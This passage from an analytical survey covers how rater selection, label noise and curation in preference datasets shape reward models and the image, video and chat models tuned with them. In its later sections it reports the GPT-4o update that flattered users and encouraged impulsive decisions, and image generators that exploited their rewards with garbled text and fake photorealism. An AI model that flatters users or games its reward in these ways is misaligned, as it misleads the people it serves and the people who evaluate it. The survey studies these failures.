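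Other studies find that raters' demographics matter less. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged which of two actions was preferable in each scenario. Different demographic groups chose the action that displayed a given trait at similar rates, though these averages could hide opposite differences on particular scenarios. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which traits such as age, gender, income and politics explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators. The effect of demographics seems to depend on the task. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), demographics predicted ratings of toxic comments and of doctors' communication fairly well, but ratings of chatbot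 safety only weakly.

A trait can explain very little of the variation in individual choices and still determine what a reward model learns. Suppose two groups of equal size choose between X and Y, and one picks X 55% of the time while the other picks it 45% of the time. Group membership then explains only 0.05² / 0.25 = 1% of the variance in choices, yet a reward model trained on the first group ranks X first, and one trained on the second ranks Y first. If age explains this little, it is a poor basis for guessing one person's taste, but recruiting only young raters could still change which option the model prefers.

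Topic and individual taste are hard to separate, because people ask about different things. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) examined 115 of Chatbot Arena's most active users and found one whose prompts covered four main topics and another whose prompts covered more than 20. The newest estimate of how much each matters comes from the Arena simulation by Fradkin and colleagues. Choosing a model by the prompt alone won 54% of the time, and adding the user's tastes raised that to 65%. Adding tastes accounted for 69% of the total gain in predicted satisfaction. Giving each user one favourite model for every prompt won 55% of the time, about as often as choosing by the prompt alone. The simulation describes users by their tastes, not by age or country.

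PRISM-X, which tested real people, found a much smaller benefit from tailoring a model to the individual. Kirk and colleagues tuned one model on everyone's PRISM labels and another that also learned a separate code for each participant. On a 100-point scale, returning participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the untuned original and the personalized model 5.8 points above the original. Pooled labels therefore produced about three-quarters of the improvement.

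These results conflict less than they seem to. Fradkin and colleagues calculated their 65% by assuming that the service already knows each user's tastes and can pick from ten finished answers. When they simulated learning those tastes from 40 choices per user, the service achieved only 58% of the extra gain. PRISM's participants had supplied a median of 19 comparisons, two years before the test. A pooled model can also adapt to people indirectly through what they ask, especially if they return to the same topics.

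## Can more data make up for a skewed source?

If a source attracts unusual raters, collecting more labels from it can reduce some kinds of error but not others.

Collecting more labels reduces random error, which comes from chance in who is asked. If a population is evenly split between outputs X and Y, a random sample of 500 people will typically miss the true 50% by about 2.2 points, and a random sample of 50,000 by about 0.2. The error shrinks more slowly if the labels aren't independent, as with Pick-a-Pic's repeated prompts or the 50 volunteers who gave most of one LAION dataset's ratings. Selection bias arises when people who like X are more likely to end up in the data, and collecting more labels in the same way doesn't reduce it.

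### Five million votes worth 526

Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of an average. For each member of the population, record whether they took part (1 or 0) and which output they prefer (1 for X, 0 for Y). Then

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between taking part and the answer, f is the share of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the whole population. The participants' average minus the population's average equals the covariance between taking part and the answer, divided by f. That covariance is ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, and dividing it by f gives the formula. The only assumption is that the recorded answers are what people really think, so the formula doesn't account for careless clicks.

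Suppose an image platform has 100 million users, evenly split between two styles, and 5 million of them cast one vote each. Then f is 0.05, the square root is 4.36 and σ is 0.5. If the correlation is 0.01, the error is 0.01 × 4.36 × 0.5 = 0.022, so the vote comes out at 52.2% for X. The effective sample size is approximately

f / ((1 − f) × ρ²) = 0.05 / (0.95 × 0.0001) = 526.

The 5 million votes are about as accurate as a random sample of 526 users. Treating them as a random sample would give a margin of error of 0.04 points, about a fiftieth of the actual error.

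Here, a correlation of 0.01 means that 5.22% of X's supporters vote, compared with 4.78% of Y's. Slightly greater enthusiasm among X's supporters would be enough to produce this gap. If another 5 million people vote in the same proportions, the error stays at 2.2 points. The square root in Meng's formula falls from 4.36 to 3, but the correlation rises from 0.010 to about 0.015, which offsets the decrease.

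For a reward model, an error of this size matters mainly when opinion is closely divided. If users were evenly split, the model would still learn a score gap of 0.09 in favor of X. Retraining a generator with τ = 0.1, as in the first section's example, would then raise how often it produces X from 50% to about 71%. If 60% of users preferred X, the same bias would exaggerate X's lead without changing the ranking.

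Nobody can calculate ρ from the dataset alone, because everyone in it took part. Meng estimated it for the 2016 US presidential election by comparing a large survey with the result, but preference datasets have no comparable result to check against. In the election, the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and saying so in the survey was about −0.005. At that level, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

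Meng also concludes that when researchers combine sources, small, careful samples should get much more weight than their share of the data. If the image platform also polled 2,000 users at random, that poll should get about 79% of the weight in a combined estimate (2,000 / 2,526). Simply pooling the poll with the votes would give it 0.04%.

### A quarter of a million answers a week

Official records of COVID-19 vaccinations gave researchers a rare chance to test large surveys against a known answer. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The largest, run through Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. By the end of May 2021, it put the share with at least one dose at 70%, when the true figure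 was 53% (Harvard University, *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox Harvard researchers say*, 2021). A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high.

The third survey, by Axios and Ipsos, had only about 1,000 responses per round. It was off by 4.2 points in mid-May, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and lent tablets to people without internet access.

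Meng's formula explains the Facebook survey's 17-point error. With 250,000 responses from a population of roughly 255 million American adults, an error that large implies a correlation of about 0.01, the same as on the imaginary image platform. The survey's error is almost eight times the platform's because the survey reached 0.1% of its population and the platform reached 5%. Bradley and colleagues calculate that the survey's effective sample size had fallen below 10 by April.

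Adjusting for demographics did not solve the problem. The Facebook survey had too few people without a college degree and did not correct for education. But the Census Bureau's survey corrected for both education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. The errors had grown from a few points in January, so the surveys exaggerated the rise in vaccination as well as its level.

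Surveys in other countries were also inaccurate. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024) compared two surveys in India and found an average error of 37% in one with a median of 25,000 responses, and 14% in one with 2,700. The smaller survey's error was still large, so a small sample has to be well chosen too. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) found that 29 of 34 surveys in Germany differed significantly from the official rate for adults under 60, and 24 of those 29 were too high.

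### What extra labels can fix

More labels help against random mistakes. Suppose 55% of people prefer X, but raters accidentally swap 30% of the labels. X's share falls to 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.52, or 52%. X still leads, but it takes about six times as many labels to establish its lead as firmly as before. If selection bias had instead reduced X's share to 48%, more labels would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

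In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) made an early attempt to compare preference datasets by their size, their tolerance of label noise and how much their paired answers differ. They trained reward models on HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, Chatbot Arena votes and UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model. To test noise tolerance, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of pairs. They report that accuracy held up until 30% to 40% of labels were wrong.

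That description is generous. With 30% of labels swapped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Guessing scores 50%, so a model with a best accuracy of 70% that kept 79% of it would score about 55% and lose most of what it had learned. However, as the arithmetic predicts, the swaps pulled the predicted probabilities towards 50% rather than reversing them.

Larger training sets raised accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but often left scores on RewardBench, an outside benchmark, unchanged and sometimes lowered them. PKU-SafeRLHF gave the best safety scores at every size tested, and 10,000 of its examples beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Choosing pairs whose answers differed more in meaning helped the smallest model but made little difference to the larger ones. Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone releasing a dataset report how much better a model performs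 when trained on all of it than on a tenth or a quarter of it.

Extra labels can help a lot at first, even from a skewed source, because a reward model has to learn many preferences, and some concern features that few pairs contain. Suppose a source overstates people's liking for some feature by 2.2 points, and the two outputs differ in that feature in 1% of pairs. A dataset of 10,000 labels has only 100 relevant ones, which give a typical random error of 5 points, more than twice the bias. The two errors are equal at about 53,000 labels. At 5 million, the random error is 0.2 points and nearly all the remaining error is bias.

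WorldPM, an Alibaba project, shows a similar division in reward models trained on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers. With more training, the models steadily improved at spotting answers with planted errors or irrelevant content. The largest also improved on questions with right answers, such as mathematics and coding. But on three tests of subjective preference (Chatbot Arena votes, HelpSteer2's expert ratings and GPT-4's judgements), the models soon stopped improving or got worse.

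Wang and colleagues suspect that Stack Exchange voters and the tests' judges have different tastes, at least in style. Early in training, the models were right 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when voters had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the shorter answers then rose slowly while accuracy on the longer ones held steady, so the models did learn about less common cases from the extra data. They also came to favour length less, which hurt their scores on tests whose judges liked long answers. Adjusting the tests for style improved the larger models' results, but results still didn't improve with more training data.

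The project also compared sources at equal size, which is rare. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter network on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites:

| Source of the pairs | Chatbot Arena votes | Questions with right answers | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% |

Scores on RewardBench differ by up to 15 points between sites, even though all three supplied votes on answers written by people. The sites differ in their prompts and answers as well as their voters. Data from Stack Exchange's mathematics forum alone predicted Arena votes as well as data from the whole site (62.9%), so the narrower source was no worse for predicting general chat preferences.

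### Arena's image votes

The largest recent test of scale in image generation comes from Arena itself. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) removed careless voters and poor prompts, then trained a reward model on about 5 million votes that visitors cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. They used the reward model to tune FLUX.2-dev, an open-weight image generator, on 10,000 Arena prompts.

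Tuning the generator on preference labels alone did not measurably improve it. The tuned generator beat its untuned version in 50.7% of comparisons when the Arena reward model was the only reward, and in 46.1% when PickScore was. In both cases the predicted reward kept rising while the images followed their prompts less and less closely. Ban and colleagues explain that a single score lets gains in beauty offset missing content, and that beauty is easier to improve.

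They therefore added three checks, all carried out by an AI model that looks at the image:

- **Faithfulness:** a list of yes-or-no questions about what the prompt asked for, averaging 18 per prompt. The reward is the share answered yes.
- **Constraints:** similar questions about unrequested additions, used only when the prompt calls for strict adherence. A request for a logo with no background qualifies, but "cat in red moccasins" leaves room for invention.
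- **Vetoes:** tests for two tricks the generator had learned, adding garbled text and making illustrations look like photographs. In one case, a prompt for a storybook picture in the style of Elsa Beskow produced something close to a photo. A veto cancels any positive preference reward for that image.

The first two checks and the preference reward are converted to a common scale and weighted equally. With these three rewards and no vetoes, the win rate rose to 64.2%. Tuning on faithfulness alone gave only 36.6%, so the preference votes still mattered. The vetoes did not raise the win rate by themselves, but averaging the weights of two generators, one trained with vetoes and one without, brought it to 66.0%. Giving a bonus for avoiding the tricks worked much worse than the veto (52.6% against 63.5%), because the generator could exploit the bonus too.

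To measure the effect of scale, the researchers saved the reward model at four points in its training and used each version to tune a generator with the same added checks. The second column below is calculated from the reward model's batch size of about 1,000 pairs.

| Preference pairs seen by the reward model | Approximate training updates | Tuned generator's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.537 |
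| 100,000 | 100 | 0.607 |
| 500,000 | 500 | 0.611 |
| 5.6 million | 5,500 | 0.642 |

The win rate rises at every step, but most of the gain comes early. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 pairs added 7 points, and the next 5.5 million added 3.5. The gain from 100,000 to 500,000 is far too small to distinguish from chance, since the final win rate alone has a 95% interval of 0.617 to 0.666. That interval also excludes variation between training runs, because the team trained each generator only once.

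The first row probably understates what 10,000 labels can do. All four reward models are snapshots taken during a single pass through the data, so the first had been updated only about ten times. A team with only 10,000 labels would use smaller batches and perhaps go through the data more than once. The curve therefore reflects the benefits of both more data and more training.

An AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, decided all of these comparisons. The team also used it to pick the best of five versions of each generator, on the same 1,000 prompts that produced the reported win rates. The main result is in doubt because it reversed under a second judge, GPT-5.4, even though PickScore had learned from about a tenth as many labels as the full Arena reward model, collected on much older images. When each was combined with the added checks, the Arena model did better than PickScore under Gemini (64.2%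 against 58.1%) but worse under GPT-5.4 (56.1% against 61.1%).

### A better fit to Arena

Blind human votes on Arena confirmed part of the improvement. The final version of FLUX.2-dev scored 69 points above the original, for an expected win rate of about 60% against it. Tuning a second generator, Ideogram 4, without vetoes or weight averaging raised its score by about 20 points, for an expected win rate of 53%.

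But those voters came from the same platform that supplied the 5 million training votes, the tuning prompts and the 1,000 test prompts. If Arena's visitors like more dramatic lighting than other people do, a reward model trained on more of their votes will learn that taste more precisely, and they will later vote for images that reflect it. The rising curve is good evidence that more Arena votes help a generator suit Arena's visitors, but it can't establish that the generator suits other people better.

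Ban and colleagues also tested 791 prompts from a public benchmark. The generator tuned with the full reward model won 56.3% of comparisons on these prompts, compared with 64.2% on Arena's. They suggest that the outside prompts are simpler and leave less room for improvement, but a closer fit to Arena's prompts would also explain the drop. They did not repeat the comparison of data sizes on the outside prompts, and Gemini was again the judge, so it remains untested whether more data would help the generator satisfy other people's preferences.

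A chatbot experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* supports the same conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a small language model for the same number of steps, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples. Win rates against a fixed opponent on Arena-style prompts, as judged by an AI, were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

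Part of that advantage may come from repetition, because 7.3% of Arena's prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the following month. The flat MMLU scores are weaker evidence of a narrow fit to Arena than they look, since there's little reason to expect a model to learn more facts by learning to write answers that people like. Testing against another group's preferences would have been a better way to check for a narrow fit.

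### Volume against curation

In the Arena image study, a generator tuned on 100,000 unfiltered prompts had a win rate 3.6 points lower than one tuned on 10,000 filtered prompts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the same trade-off between quantity and filtering for preference labels, on a much larger scale.

The researchers gathered 40 million pairs of chatbot answers from more than 40 public sources. Human annotators first checked a small set, using search engines and AI assistants but making the final decision themselves. Language models then labelled more pairs, guided by similar human-checked examples. For the remaining millions, the researchers used automatic filters that relied heavily on reward models trained on the earlier labels. They kept 26 million pairs.

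In a trial with an early version of the dataset, which had 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the small starting set did not improve the reward model. Adding filtered pairs kept raising its average score across benchmarks. About 290,000 filtered pairs, 1.8% of the 16 million, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outscore the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

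How people did the checking mattered a lot. The starting model averaged 71.0 on the benchmarks. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this to 71.4, which could be chance, because the sets of pairs compared already differed by up to 0.6 points. Giving annotators a description of what a good answer needed raised the average to 72.1, and also letting them use search engines and AI tools raised it to 74.2. In a separate test, filtering by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points.

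These results don't show that curation removes selection bias. Liu and colleagues kept pairs whose labels agreed with their own annotators, so their filters, like HelpSteer3-Preference's, removed unusual tastes along with mistakes. Liu and colleagues also improved their scores by adding discarded pairs back with the labels reversed, which corrects errors but also reverses some people's real preferences.

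The filtered data also helped predict choices by people outside the project. On a test made of Chatbot Arena votes, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.3%, compared with 64.2% for the earlier 70-billion-parameter one. So filtering data to match one group's judgement can also bring a reward model closer to another group's, at least where much of the original data was machine-labelled or wrong.

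## What carries over into trained models, and can it be corrected?

A skew in preference labels affects users only if it survives training, which can weaken or enlarge it. Some of what looks like raters' taste may instead come from the network the reward model started from, or from the generator that developers later tune with the reward model.

### Who appears in the videos?

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traces preferences about gender and ethnicity from HPD v2 and Pick-a-Pic into the reward models trained on those datasets, and then into a video generator. It covers 42 activities, such as baking, fishing and cleaning.

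Some comparisons in HPD v2 and Pick-a-Pic pair an image of a man with an image of a woman. HPD v2's contractors preferred the man for 18 of the 26 activities with usable pairs, while Pick-a-Pic's users preferred the woman for 11 of 18. Neither result is strong evidence of a gender preference. If raters had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about half the time.

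Cai and colleagues also report a strong preference for White people, who make up 43% of the people in the preferred images in HPD v2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. These percentages can't establish a preference without the same figures for the rejected images. If 43% of the people in HPD v2's rejected images were also White, the contractors had no preference.

To test the reward models, the researchers generated 100 pictures for each combination of activity, ethnicity and gender. They used each reward model to score the pictures against a prompt that named the ethnicity but not the gender, then subtracted the women's average score from the men's. They then tuned the video generator with each reward model and gave it prompts that also didn't specify gender. AI models classified the gender and ethnicity of the people in the videos. On a sample of 400 videos, their labels matched the majority label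 from human annotators 99% of the time for gender and 83% for ethnicity.

The last column below converts the published gender scores into the share of videos that showed a man.

| Reward model used for tuning | Men's score minus women's (standard deviations) | Videos showing a man |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPS v2 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
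| Trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

The last two rows come from an experiment by Cai and colleagues, who made 2.94 million pairs, each with a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. The man always won in one dataset, and the woman always won in the other. Everything else was the same, so the gap between 98% and 65% comes from the labels alone, as did the difference when other researchers reversed 1,000 of Arena's votes. But the generator's original tendency to show men persisted even when the labels favoured the woman in every such pair, with men still appearing in nearly two-thirds of the videos.

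Real labels had less consistent effects. CLIP, the network that PickScore and both versions of HPS v2 started from, slightly favoured women (−0.07). Training on HPD v2 moved the score 0.68 towards men, far more than chance would. Training on Pick-a-Pic moved it only 0.04 towards women, which chance easily explains. (These differences measure the labels' effect exactly only if the researchers tested the same version of CLIP that the reward models started from.)

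Yet PickScore, which scored men and women almost equally, cut the share of men in the videos from 90% to 69%. The model trained to prefer women had about six times PickScore's tilt but cut the share by only four more points. A reward model's tilt therefore doesn't predict how much it will change a generator's output. PickScore's result also suggests that Cai and colleagues are wrong to argue that a neutral reward model would reinforce the generator's bias toward men. They did not tune the generator with plain CLIP, so their results don't show how much of the change required preference labels.

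The large drop in White people's dominance that the paper reports after tuning with HPS v2 or HPSv2.1 seems to be an artefact of how it scores ethnicity. Each score is a group's share of the videos minus an equal share, which should be one-seventh because there are seven groups. But the published scores add up to zero across only the groups that appeared, so the equal share must have been one-half when two groups appeared and one-quarter when four did.

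With this undone, White people's share is 89% before tuning and, after tuning, 87% with HPS v2, 93% with HPSv2.1 and 88% with PickScore. The imbalance was there before the preference labels, which changed it little.

### What raises the score of a single picture?

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, adjusted the random noise from which each picture starts, without changing the generators. Their method makes 100 small changes to the noise, each chosen to raise the reward model's score. The prompt stays the same, so the final picture shows what the reward model scores highly.

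One set of prompts asked for full-body photographs of men and women in everyday situations, such as riding a bike or eating pizza. Optimizing for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. This was the largest increase for any reward model in the study. Exposed skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

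CLIP was among the models that produced a smaller increase, so Pick-a-Pic's labels probably added to the problem. The explicit images in that dataset are the most obvious possible cause. But ImageReward, which used paid annotators, and the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor showed similar gaps between women and men on one of the three generators, so the source of the labels can't be the whole explanation.

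The second experiment tested whether optimization changes a person's apparent race. Abdel Magid and colleagues searched for noise that would make a generator draw, say, an Asian woman when the prompt asked only for a doctor. They then optimized the picture and compared the person in it, before and after optimization, with photographs of people who had reported their own race. White subjects nearly always stayed White, but optimizing for HPS v2 turned 89.2% of non-White subjects White. The figures were 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP.

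Non-White subjects kept their apparent race more often when the researchers ran the optimization in reverse, to lower the reward score, so the direction of the reward matters. The generators' return to their usual output therefore doesn't fully explain the changes, though it may contribute, since noise that produces an Asian woman for "doctor" is hard to find and a small push might undo it.

CLIP's 36.2% suggests how much drift can occur without preference labels. The other 53 points for HPS v2 may not all come from its labels, because the optimization may have pushed the pictures harder for some reward models than for others. The models score on different scales, so the researchers gave each its own weight, from 0.01 for CLIP to 5 for HPS v2.

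When Abdel Magid and colleagues scored existing sets of closely matched faces, HPS v2 and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for prompts such as "dishonest". The pictures that raters compared may explain this better than raters favouring people who look like themselves. If the image generators of the time drew White faces with fewer flaws, raters who only wanted well-made pictures would have chosen White faces more often. Favouring people who look like themselves would probably have led raters to choose Asian faces, because HPD v2's labelers were paid in yuan and ImageReward's guidelines refer to the Chinese cultural environment.

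Reward models that use no preference labels can also be biased. VQAScore uses a question-answering model to check whether a picture matches its prompt. It ranked pictures of White people highest for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones.

Cai and colleagues found that HPS v2 scored White people lower, relative to other groups, than CLIP did, but Abdel Magid and colleagues found that it ranked White people first. One study used pictures of activities and the other used faces with adjectives and occupations, so the direction of the bias may depend on the task.

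### Thumbs-up for flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

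Adding a new signal can make the combined reward favor a flattering answer even if the old signal doesn't change. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a candid one, while the users' signal scores it 0.6 points above. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the users' signal has 20%, the flattering answer scores 0.12 points lower overall, but at 60% and 40% it scores 0.06 points higher.

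OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer account also blames changes to how the model used memory and recent information, and says each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no figures for what would have happened without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. User feedback probably contributed, but we can't say how much.

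OpenAI's tests also relied on user approval. Before the launch, a small group of users tried the new model, and OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and how much they used it. The users liked the model, but a flattering model will do well in such a test if users reward flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the launch.

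### Two versions of Llama 4

Meta's Llama 4 gives some idea of how much a model can gain by suiting Arena's voters. In the spring of 2025 Meta entered an experimental version that came second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

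LMArena then tested the version Meta had released to the public, and Neowin reports that it ranked below rivals that were months old. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental model was "customized" to optimize for human preference. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid custom models.

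The two versions belong to the same family, so the drop suggests that tuning for voters can matter a great deal. But we don't know what else Meta changed, and the experimental model's answers may have been better as well as livelier.

### Taking style out of the score

LMArena can adjust its leaderboard for style by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + γ × difference in style).

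Style here means countable features such as length, headings, lists and bold type. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but A always uses headings and B uses them half the time. Suppose also that voters choose an answer with headings over one without them 60% of the time. A then wins 60% of contests when B omits headings and 50% when B uses them, or 55% overall. The ordinary rating model scores A 0.20 higher than B. With the extra style term, the model attributes the 10-percentage-point difference between the two kinds of contest to headings (γ = 0.41), and A's lead disappears.

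This works only because B's style varies. If B never used headings, A would win 60% of every kind of contest, and we couldn't tell from this pair's votes whether people liked the headings or the content. The adjustment also assumes that headings have no value of their own. If better models use tables because some questions need them, removing the effect of tables also removes credit for better answers.

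Developers can also find features that the formula leaves out, such as emoticons or flattery, which counting headings and words does not correct for. Adjusting a leaderboard also leaves the votes unchanged, so a reward model trained on them will still learn to reward headings unless its own scores are corrected in a similar way. Some researchers have proposed such a correction for attractive faces.

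### Filtering and weighting raters

Another remedy is to remove unreliable raters, usually by checking whether they agree with other raters or with the researchers. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that OpenAI used a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with its researchers when it recruited labelers for InstructGPT.

Agreement with the majority is a poor test of whether raters are careful when people have different tastes. Suppose 80% of raters belong to group A and choose X 80% of the time, while the rest belong to group B and choose X 30% of the time, so that X is the majority's choice. Someone who clicks at random agrees with the majority half the time, but a careful member of group B agrees only 30% of the time. Any cut-off on agreement that removes the random clickers will remove group B first. The choice rate for X then rises from 70% to 80%, which makes the data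 look cleaner.

A fairer test is whether raters give the same answer when asked the same question again. Another option is to check which raters agree with each other, since members of a minority tend to do so and random clickers don't consistently agree with anyone.

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, use a method of this second kind, which gives each rater a weight instead of dropping some of them. It codes every choice as +1 or −1 and measures how closely each pair of raters' answers vary together. If each comparison has a right answer and raters make independent mistakes, a rater's weight is roughly proportional to

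2 × accuracy − 1.

If three raters are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, their weights are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, so the first outvotes the other two. A simple majority vote would be right 83% of the time, and the weighted vote 90%.

Chhan and colleagues tested the method on simulated crowds of 7 to 15 raters comparing the movements of simulated robots. It usually beat a majority vote, especially when the raters differed widely in accuracy. But the method assumes that most raters share one goal. A member of group B who chooses the majority's favourite 30% of the time gets a weight of −0.4, so the method counts their choices in reverse. This makes sense if the rater is deliberately giving wrong answers, but not if they like different pictures.

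A developer can at least use the weights to detect that such a minority exists, and could then train a separate reward model for it. This requires several raters per comparison and a record of who they were, which rules out most of InstructGPT's data and all of HPD v2.

### Reweighting 1,000 labels

If a dataset records which group each rater belongs to, a developer can keep everyone and change how much each label counts:

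weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the labels.

Suppose group A supplied 900 of 1,000 labels and group B supplied 100, but the target population is half A and half B. Each label from A gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56, and each label from B gets 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. If A chooses X 80% of the time and B chooses it 30% of the time, weighting lowers the overall rate for X from 75% to 55%, which is the rate in the target population.

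The correction makes the estimate less precise, because half of it now rests on 100 labels. The usual formula for the effective sample size is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360.

The margin of error around the 55% is about five points, so the developer can barely tell that the population prefers X. More labels from A would hardly help, because even an unlimited number couldn't raise the effective sample size above 400. About 250 more labels from B would bring it back to 1,000. If B had supplied only 10 of the labels, each would need a weight of 50 and the effective sample size would be about 40.

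Reweighting does nothing if the dataset doesn't record the relevant trait. Suppose A consists of AI enthusiasts and B of casual users, but the developer knows only each rater's age. If enthusiasts supplied 90% of the labels in every age group, weighting the ages to match the population leaves the choice rate at 75%. The American vaccine surveys had this kind of problem even after demographic weighting. Even when the dataset records the trait, reweighting assumes that the casual users who voted resemble those who didn't.

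If group B never votes, there are no labels to reweight. Group A's half of the population contributes 0.5 × 80 = 40 percentage points to the choice rate for X, and group B's half could contribute from 0 to 50. The true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, and more labels from A would not narrow that range. The developer has to recruit members of B or assume that they resemble some group that did vote.

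### Reward models that allow for disagreement

Some methods try to represent disagreement without knowing who the raters are. *MixDPO* (2026), by Imai, Heydari and colleagues, starts from the usual rule in direct preference optimization,

P(X over Y) = σ(β × d),

where d is the difference in score and β sets how sharply people distinguish between the two outputs. Ordinary DPO uses one fixed β. Imai and colleagues draw it from a distribution that the model learns during training, and average the resulting probabilities.

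This lets some preferences be stronger than others, but β is always positive, so every rater leans towards the same output and the method can't represent a group that prefers Y to X. Imai and colleagues say they model the strength of preferences, not their direction.

The results depend on the dataset and the distribution. With a gamma distribution, a small language model tuned on PRISM had a win rate of 62.3% against a model without preference tuning, compared with 51.1% for ordinary DPO. On HH-RLHF, the gamma version did worse than DPO, with a win rate of 58.2% compared with 69.3%. The log-normal version did better than DPO on both datasets, with 59.6% on PRISM and 71.7% on HH-RLHF, though the second gain is small enough to be chance. GPT-4 Turbo judged all the comparisons.

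Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning comes closer to representing opposed tastes because it gives each output a range of scores instead of a single score. Suppose half of raters would score X at 2 and half at −2, while everyone would score Z at 0. An ordinary reward model may score both at about 0. But against an output everyone scores at −1, X wins 61% of the time and Z wins 73%. Against an output everyone scores at 1, X wins 39% and Z wins 27%. X's results are closer to 50% both times, and the model can use this to detect disagreement about X. A developer who wants to avoid badly displeasing half of users could then choose Z.

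As Chhan and colleagues note, this method doesn't use raters' identities. It may therefore confuse disagreement with inattention, which also pulls results towards 50%.

When a dataset does record the source of each label, the reward model can include it directly:

P(X over Y) = σ(s(X) − s(Y) + γ_source × difference in a feature).

Arena's voters disliked refusals, while HH-RLHF's crowd workers tended to favour them. A model with a separate γ for each source could learn both preferences from the merged data instead of averaging them. However, the difference between the learned preferences would still include any effect of the datasets' different prompts and answers.

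To score a new answer, someone must also decide whose γ to use. Jury learning, a 2022 method that Coyne discusses, makes this decision explicit by modeling each annotator separately and letting the developer choose which groups of annotators decide the score, and in what proportions.

### What are the labels for?

Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can play. They can extend the developer's own judgement to cases that the developer has no time to consider. They can provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a model should behave. The role determines what counts as an error and which remedies make sense:

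| What the labels are for | What a dissenting label is | Filter by agreement? | Reweight groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in for the developer | A mistake, if the developer disagrees | Yes | No |
| Evidence about a fact | A mistake, or knowledge that others lack | Sometimes | Only to favour people who know more |
| Evidence about a community's views | Part of the answer | No | Yes, to match the community |
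| Giving the public a say | A vote | No | Depends on what is fair |

Suppose 60 of 100 raters find a joke acceptable and 40 find it offensive. If the raters are standing in for a developer who finds it offensive, the 60 who accept it are wrong. If they represent a community, the correct result is that 60% find the joke acceptable, and removing the other 40 ratings would be an error. If they have the authority to decide, the developer should allow the joke under majority rule, unless the process gives extra weight to the people the joke targets.

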